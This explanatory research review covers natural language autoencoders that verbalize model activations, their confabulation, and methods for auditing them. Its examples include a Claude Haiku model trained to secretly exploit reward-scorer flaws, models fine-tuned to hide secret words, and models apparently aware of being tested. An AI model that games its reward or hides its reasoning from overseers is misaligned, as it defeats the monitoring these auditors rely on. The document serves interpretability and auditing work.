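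Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some of the best evidence of this kind. They fine-tuned copies of four models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it, then gave all the copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At the positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbalizers came from the original models, so they contained no information about which word went with which copy. Text inversion can't explain the difference either, because the text was the same for every copy.

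Another check uses an activation that no text produced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) combines the activations of three words into an analogy, like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checks whether the description names the word that completes it. The third word might suggest the answer by itself, so one control counts only analogies where descriptions of that word alone never mention the answer. The controls indicate that the answer comes from the combined activation.

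A third kind of test uses questions that a model struggles to answer from the text alone. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. Descriptions that merely repeated the text would not have helped it. The text did contain the information, since the stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from it than Qwen did. The descriptions seem to have included information that Qwen had registered but couldn't report when asked.

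### Changing the examples and nothing else

The experiments with the Carthage sentence and the deliberately false example texts changed only the warm-start summaries, so they directly replaced the prior. For the false texts, comparing the figures from before and after reinforcement learning shows what the training did and did not correct.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
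| Variance explained after full training | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost closed a large gap in reconstruction but hardly made the second system's claims more plausible. As with the black hole images, we can't tell which prior to trust from how well an output fits the data.

One possible explanation is that the reconstructor relies mostly on a few correct details. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last word, explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also differ from text to text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to use.

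The experiment used a small model and little training data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 is considerably more accurate. About 64% of its claims about a text's themes are plausible, as are 28% of its claims about names and 24% of its claims about details. But it explains only about 61% of the variance, less than either system in the table.

### Unsupported claims that still carry information

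In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They split each description into claims and had a language model compare these with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

But the descriptions were still useful. Another language model, given only the description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but it contains the invented names "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These are wrong but sound similar to the right one, so they can still help a reconstructor.

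Studies differ on whether training makes confabulation worse. Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved in all three models they retrained, and plausibility also declined for normal summaries in the warm-start series. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of confabulation for Claude models. The studies used different models and judges, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

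The descriptions usually show what a conversation was about, but they are a poor guide to exactly what happened in it. Denamganaï asked language models to pick out the true account of a conversation, and measured their gain over shuffled evidence as a share of the gap between the shuffled-evidence score and a perfect score. For Qwen, readers of the descriptions gained 58% to 74% when they only had to identify the right conversation. When the false accounts differed from the true one in just one or two claims, a language model that judged from the description gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript, it gained 92% to 100%.

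Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing one at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time. Still, a good reconstruction score for a whole paragraph is evidently little reason to trust any one sentence in it.

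A reconstruction can also depend on false wording. In Dingeto's artificial texts, where the correct content was known, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard runs. The codes were revealed by testing an independently trained reconstructor, which made little use of the coded wording but still used the true claims. Denamganaï found no sign of such codes in the released autoencoder for Qwen, but the one for Gemma seemed to have some. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing their descriptions or translating them into French only slightly reduced the variance explained, which is also evidence against extensive codes.

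### True of the text or true of the model

The confabulation rates measure whether the source text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true of the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of its activations, even at points before the message mentioned vodka, suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. A judge that compared "the user is Russian" with the text would have marked the claim as unsupported. But the claim probably described the model accurately, since the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training examples with prompts translated into English and responses left in the original language.

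A claim can also be true of the text without describing anything in the activation. "The passage is about the Joseon dynasty" may be correct even if the verbalizer inferred it from a single name and the activation contained nothing about dynasties. A high rate of claims supported by the text would then reflect how well the verbalizer guesses.

Nobody has measured the error rate for claims about the model's internal state, and the 76% to 93% range does not measure it. It seems reasonable to distrust uncheckable claims from a source whose checkable claims are mostly wrong. But statements about a model's plans could have a quite different error rate from quotations, either higher or lower.

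### Edited descriptions and awareness of tests

One way to check a claim about the model is to change the claim and predict how the model will behave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description of the model's activation suggested that the model planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though it worked only about half the time.

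The vector could have just made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more informative. When the system prompt contained a reward for even numbers, Opus usually gave an even number even if the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered Opus with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. This increased odd answers more than a random vector did. Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector may have acted like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized, in which case the result wouldn't show that the original state was a belief. The behaviour was also fragile and did not appear to replicate through the public interface.

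A useful control is to make the same word changes in the description of an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector steered the model equally well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can insert ideas into the model, but not that the original description was right.

Awareness of being tested is harder to check because we can't observe what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of them mentioned a test. As a baseline, they applied this to 50 ordinary coding sessions and counted the model as aware in 4% of them. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of these the model never mentioned a test in its own output. When the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, the rate rose or fell as predicted. When they made the prompts more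 realistic, it fell or stayed the same.

Text inversion could explain some of the effect of realistic prompts, since the text changed. It is less likely to explain the steering results, because the prompts stayed the same, although the model's replies could have changed. Steering shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction the researchers added, but not that its mentions of a test refer to a belief when there is no steering. As Šekrst and Geld note, a state that merely encodes benchmark formatting would have moved the same way.

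### When the verbalizer is a copy of the target

In another experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to secretly exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Part of its training data described a fictitious Oxford study of these flaws. AI agents then tried to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents given descriptions from a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. A typical clue was a description of an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, as a known bias of the scoring system.

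The autoencoder's training texts did not mention the fictitious study, but its verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained information about the study. The words "known bias" could have come from the activation or from those weights. Two details suggest that the activations contributed. The phrases appeared mostly at one position, just before the model's reply. Also, an autoencoder trained on a later layer produced descriptions of individual biases but not of a biased scoring system, and the weights alone would probably have supplied that idea at any layer.

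The source of the words hardly matters for finding out what the model has learned, because the model and the verbalizer learned it from the same data. But it matters a great deal for finding out what the model was computing while it wrote the recipe. The usual way to separate the model's contribution from the prior's is to change the model while keeping the prior fixed, which doesn't work if every change to the model also changes the verbalizer.

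The remedy is to use a verbalizer from before the fine-tuning, as Torrielli and colleagues did with the secret words. *Activation Oracles* likewise reports that oracles recovered facts that researchers had trained into a model, even though the oracles had never been trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. An older verbalizer may miss some information because its own training didn't cover it, as with Li and colleagues' fantasy people, so a missing description isn't strong evidence that the activations lack the information.

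Copying can also conceal information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle trained on top of a model with a hidden word rarely recovered that word. The oracle may have inherited the model's tendency not to say the word.

### What researchers have tried

The easiest remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept only the questions on which at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the cases remained. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that when a list of candidate words was available, scoring each word on it worked even better. Asking the oracle for a numerical confidence was useless, and one oracle gave higher numbers on average when its answer was wrong. However, agreement mainly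 filters out random variation, and a verbalizer that guesses a country from a name will probably make the same guess ten times.

Other remedies change the verbalizer's reward. Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones. Over a long training run this made the descriptions vague, so they used it only for the last 50 steps. This substantially improved accuracy but made the verbalizer less sensitive to concepts they had added by steering. The reward also favours statements about the text over statements about the model's internal state, which a judge usually can't check.

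The reconstructor in Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA models all the possibilities that a description leaves open, rather than giving one best guess, so descriptions are rewarded for partial information. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west. Learning that it lies on the east–west line halves the possibilities, but their average is still zero, so the description doesn't improve a single best guess. It does help Flow-NLA's reconstructor, which can rule out north and south. For Gemma-3-12B, 61% of the claims in Flow-NLA's descriptions were unsupported or contradicted, compared with 78% for the standard method, and the descriptions were about as informative.

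*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes text inversion an explicit step. Its system first reconstructs the source text without access to the question, and a separate model then answers from the reconstruction. On questions about the main idea of Llama's input, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.45 for the best earlier method. Anyone can compare the reconstruction with the source, which makes it easier to tell whether a mistake arose in reconstructing the text or in answering the question. Because the method is designed to recover the input, it isn't suited to finding out what the model being studied concluded from that input.

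Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead. It adds small predictors during training to help keep chosen facts readable by a linear probe. On the small language model Pythia-160M, a new probe could then identify false claims about these facts, even when someone had edited the description to get a good reconstruction score. A new verbalizer still stated the facts correctly less than half the time. The method also requires the developer to train the model differently and know in advance which facts will matter.

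### Auditing a description

Before looking for evidence, an auditor should split the description into claims and decide which ones matter. The auditor should then count how often each claim appears under different conditions. The table gives invented rates for two claims about a transcript. The second row uses activations from other transcripts on the same subject. For the third, the auditor gives an ordinary copy of the model the text up to the same point and asks it to write a description in the same format.

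| Source of the description | "This is a test" | "The user is Russian" |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript's own activations | 34% | 40% |
| Activations from similar transcripts | 6% | 1% |
| The text, without activations | 31% | 2% |
| Its own activations, verbalizer with a different warm start | 12% | 37% |

Both claims are rare for other transcripts, so they depend on the activations. But a model given only the text would mention a test nearly as often, so the first claim adds little to what a careful reader could guess. The first claim also becomes much less common with different example texts. The second claim passes both comparisons, so it deserves the checks that take more work.

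If the model under study is fine-tuned, the auditor should repeat the first row with a verbalizer made before the fine-tuning. Placing the same words after a different context also helps, where possible. If a claim appears just as often when the context no longer supports it, the words themselves probably prompted it.

The last check should not involve a verbalizer. For the Russian user, one could remove the supposed cues from the message and test a prediction about whether the model will still switch languages, or search the training data. SAE features can partly corroborate the descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the two generally agreed, but SAEs rely on assumptions of their own.

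An auditor also can't assume that information missing from a description is missing from the activations. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt and tested whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.
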